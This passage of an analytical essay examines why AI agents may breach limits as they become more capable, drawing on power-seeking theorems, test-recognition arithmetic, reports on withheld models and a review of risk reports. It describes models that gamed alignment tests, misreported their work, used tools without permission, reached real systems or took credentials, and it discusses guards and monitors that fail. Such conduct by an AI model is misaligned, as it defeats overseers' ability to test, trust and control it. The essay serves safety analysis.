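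The example is good evidence that the model understood the moral problem, but weak evidence of what an agent would do with real access and something to gain. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, a model could still recite and endorse a charter that it had stopped following. As an unrestrained agent becomes more capable, it also gets better at understanding rules and judging when anyone will enforce them.

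Both sides can accept that a more capable agent is better at complying with limits if it has the intended restraint, and better at evading them if it doesn't. They disagree about whether developers can produce that restraint, and whether developers could tell if they had failed.

### Do capable agents tend to seek power?

If nearly every goal made power attractive, developers would have to train against a strong general tendency. Turner and colleagues' theorem is the best-known attempt to prove that most goals make power attractive, and its proof relies on counting.

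Suppose an agent can either let someone shut it down, which leads to one permanent state called "off", or enter a room and settle in either of two states there. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 1 and 0 to the three states. A patient agent prefers shutdown only in the two where "off" gets the 3, and enters the room in the other four. With 99 states in the room and 100 different rewards, it would prefer shutdown in only one of every 100 assignments.

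The theorem generalises this to any rewards and discount rate. Roughly, if one region of the environment contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in another, then entering the larger region is optimal under at least as many orderings of the rewards as entering the other. The administrator credential opens a larger region of the server in this sense. The theorem concerns optimal agents, but it might matter more as trained agents get closer to optimal.

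Thorstad has three objections. The first is that the theorem proves less than an argument about catastrophe requires. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent gains power whenever it is better placed to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. An agent also may not pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

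In his second objection, he replaces "off" with Dreamland, a set of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, then by the same counting a patient agent prefers Dreamland in 10 of every 12 equally likely cases. Developers could then solve the problem by offering agents a large enough Dreamland. Alternatively, a sensible agent would value all ten states much as it valued "off", in which case we learn little about what agents want by counting states.

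The third objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has. If its rewards favour shutdown, it will accept shutdown, even if most reshufflings of those rewards would lead it to resist.

The Dreamland objection seriously weakens the inference from "most reward functions" to "most agents that people will build", because training doesn't assign goals at random. But Thorstad is arguing against the claim that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity. An agent without such ambitions could still take an administrator credential if it made a task easier and the agent cared too little about permission. Thorstad accepts that artificial agents, like people, may value keeping their options open and sometimes act on this. His criticism makes extreme power-seeking look less inevitable, but gives the people who run the server little reason to worry less about unauthorized access.

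### Telling restraint from good behaviour in tests

Developers mostly check for restraint by testing, and a more capable model may be better at recognising tests. Suppose an agent breaks the rules in 1% of real tasks, but never when it knows it is being tested. If it recognises nine tests in ten, developers will measure a violation rate of 0.1%. If the next model recognises 99 in 100, the measured rate will fall to 0.01%, even if that model breaks the rules just as often in real use.

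XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. The two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they noticed the evaluation.

Training can also teach a model to do well on a benchmark without making it more restrained elsewhere. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game alignment tests, and that the field has no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. Guards are easier to check because an operator can send a forbidden command and see whether the guard blocks it, and an owner check works the same way during a test as in normal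 use.

### OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's models give a rough idea of how trained restraint changes with capability. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra as substantially more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol (Fortune, 2026). In its safety overview, OpenAI also found the newer model better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

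The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, reversed part of this progress. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, and it was better than earlier models at completing hard tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

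*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful when a command fails because of a typing error, but dangerous when it fails because the agent lacks permission. An agent that has learned to treat both failures as obstacles could take a credential to finish the job.

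The sequence has only three models, and they differ in training as well as capability, so it can't establish a trend. Restraint improved with the first step up in capability and worsened with the second, which rules out a simple trend in either direction. OpenAI found the problem before release, which is modest evidence that testing works, but the tests don't show how many similar problems they missed.

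eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model behaved better in OpenAI's tests but was harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. A new model could therefore strengthen the trained limit while weakening any guard that relies on reading that reasoning.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a more complete argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It claims that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. It rates safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere.

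Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the low-risk rating as its best guess but gave a different reason. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

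This is the most direct evidence available on how the two kinds of limit hold up together, and it is discouraging. If the models are safe mainly because they can't do much harm, each gain in capability makes them less safe unless training or guards improve to compensate. Anthropic's report lists the possibility that capabilities and inclinations could change suddenly with scale, which would leave little time for those improvements.

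Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and METR says it did not change any of its own conclusions during Anthropic's review.

### How each limit fails

No limit has to last forever if people notice when it fails and can repair it before the harm becomes serious.

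| Limit | How visible a failure is | Usual repair | Harm from one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule guard | Low if the action bypasses the guard or someone has turned it off | Change a rule, permission or setting | Whatever the open route can reach |
| Judging guard | Low, because the guard has approved the action | Change its instructions, threshold or model | Often one action, but similar ones will probably pass too |
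| Trained limit | Low until the agent acts, and tests may not trigger it | Train and test the model again | Anything that the guards leave within reach |

Guards record what they block, and that record can give a false sense of how well they work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, and found three. In August 2026, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude examined 9.2 million of them that a first scan had picked out, and Anthropic found no further incidents of similar severity.

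A classifier can also be off for months without anyone realising. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an eleven-month gap. Because the filters were off, rather than too weak for the model, a better classifier would have made no difference. Operators can catch such a failure with little effort by regularly sending a harmless test request that the guard should block. A trained limit has no equally dependable check, because an agent that passes a test may still act differently on a later real task.

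Guards are usually quicker to repair than training penalties, partly because developers have to retest a model after each repair to its training. AISI could stop enabling internet access without changing Mythos 5, and an operator who learns of D can block it for every model on the server. OpenAI dealt with GPT-6.1 Astra by dropping its release and working on the safety of future models. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it strengthened both network isolation and alignment training.

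The harm a single failure can cause depends largely on which other limits are in place. An agent whose spending cap fails may waste money but still can't read the administrator credential. If trained restraint fails, every copy of the model may have the same weakness, and the remaining guards determine how much harm each copy can do. An agent that obtains the credential can switch those guards off, so the credential needs stronger protection than any individual file on the server. A person could keep it on a separate machine that the agent has no connection to, where better planning wouldn't help the agent steal it.
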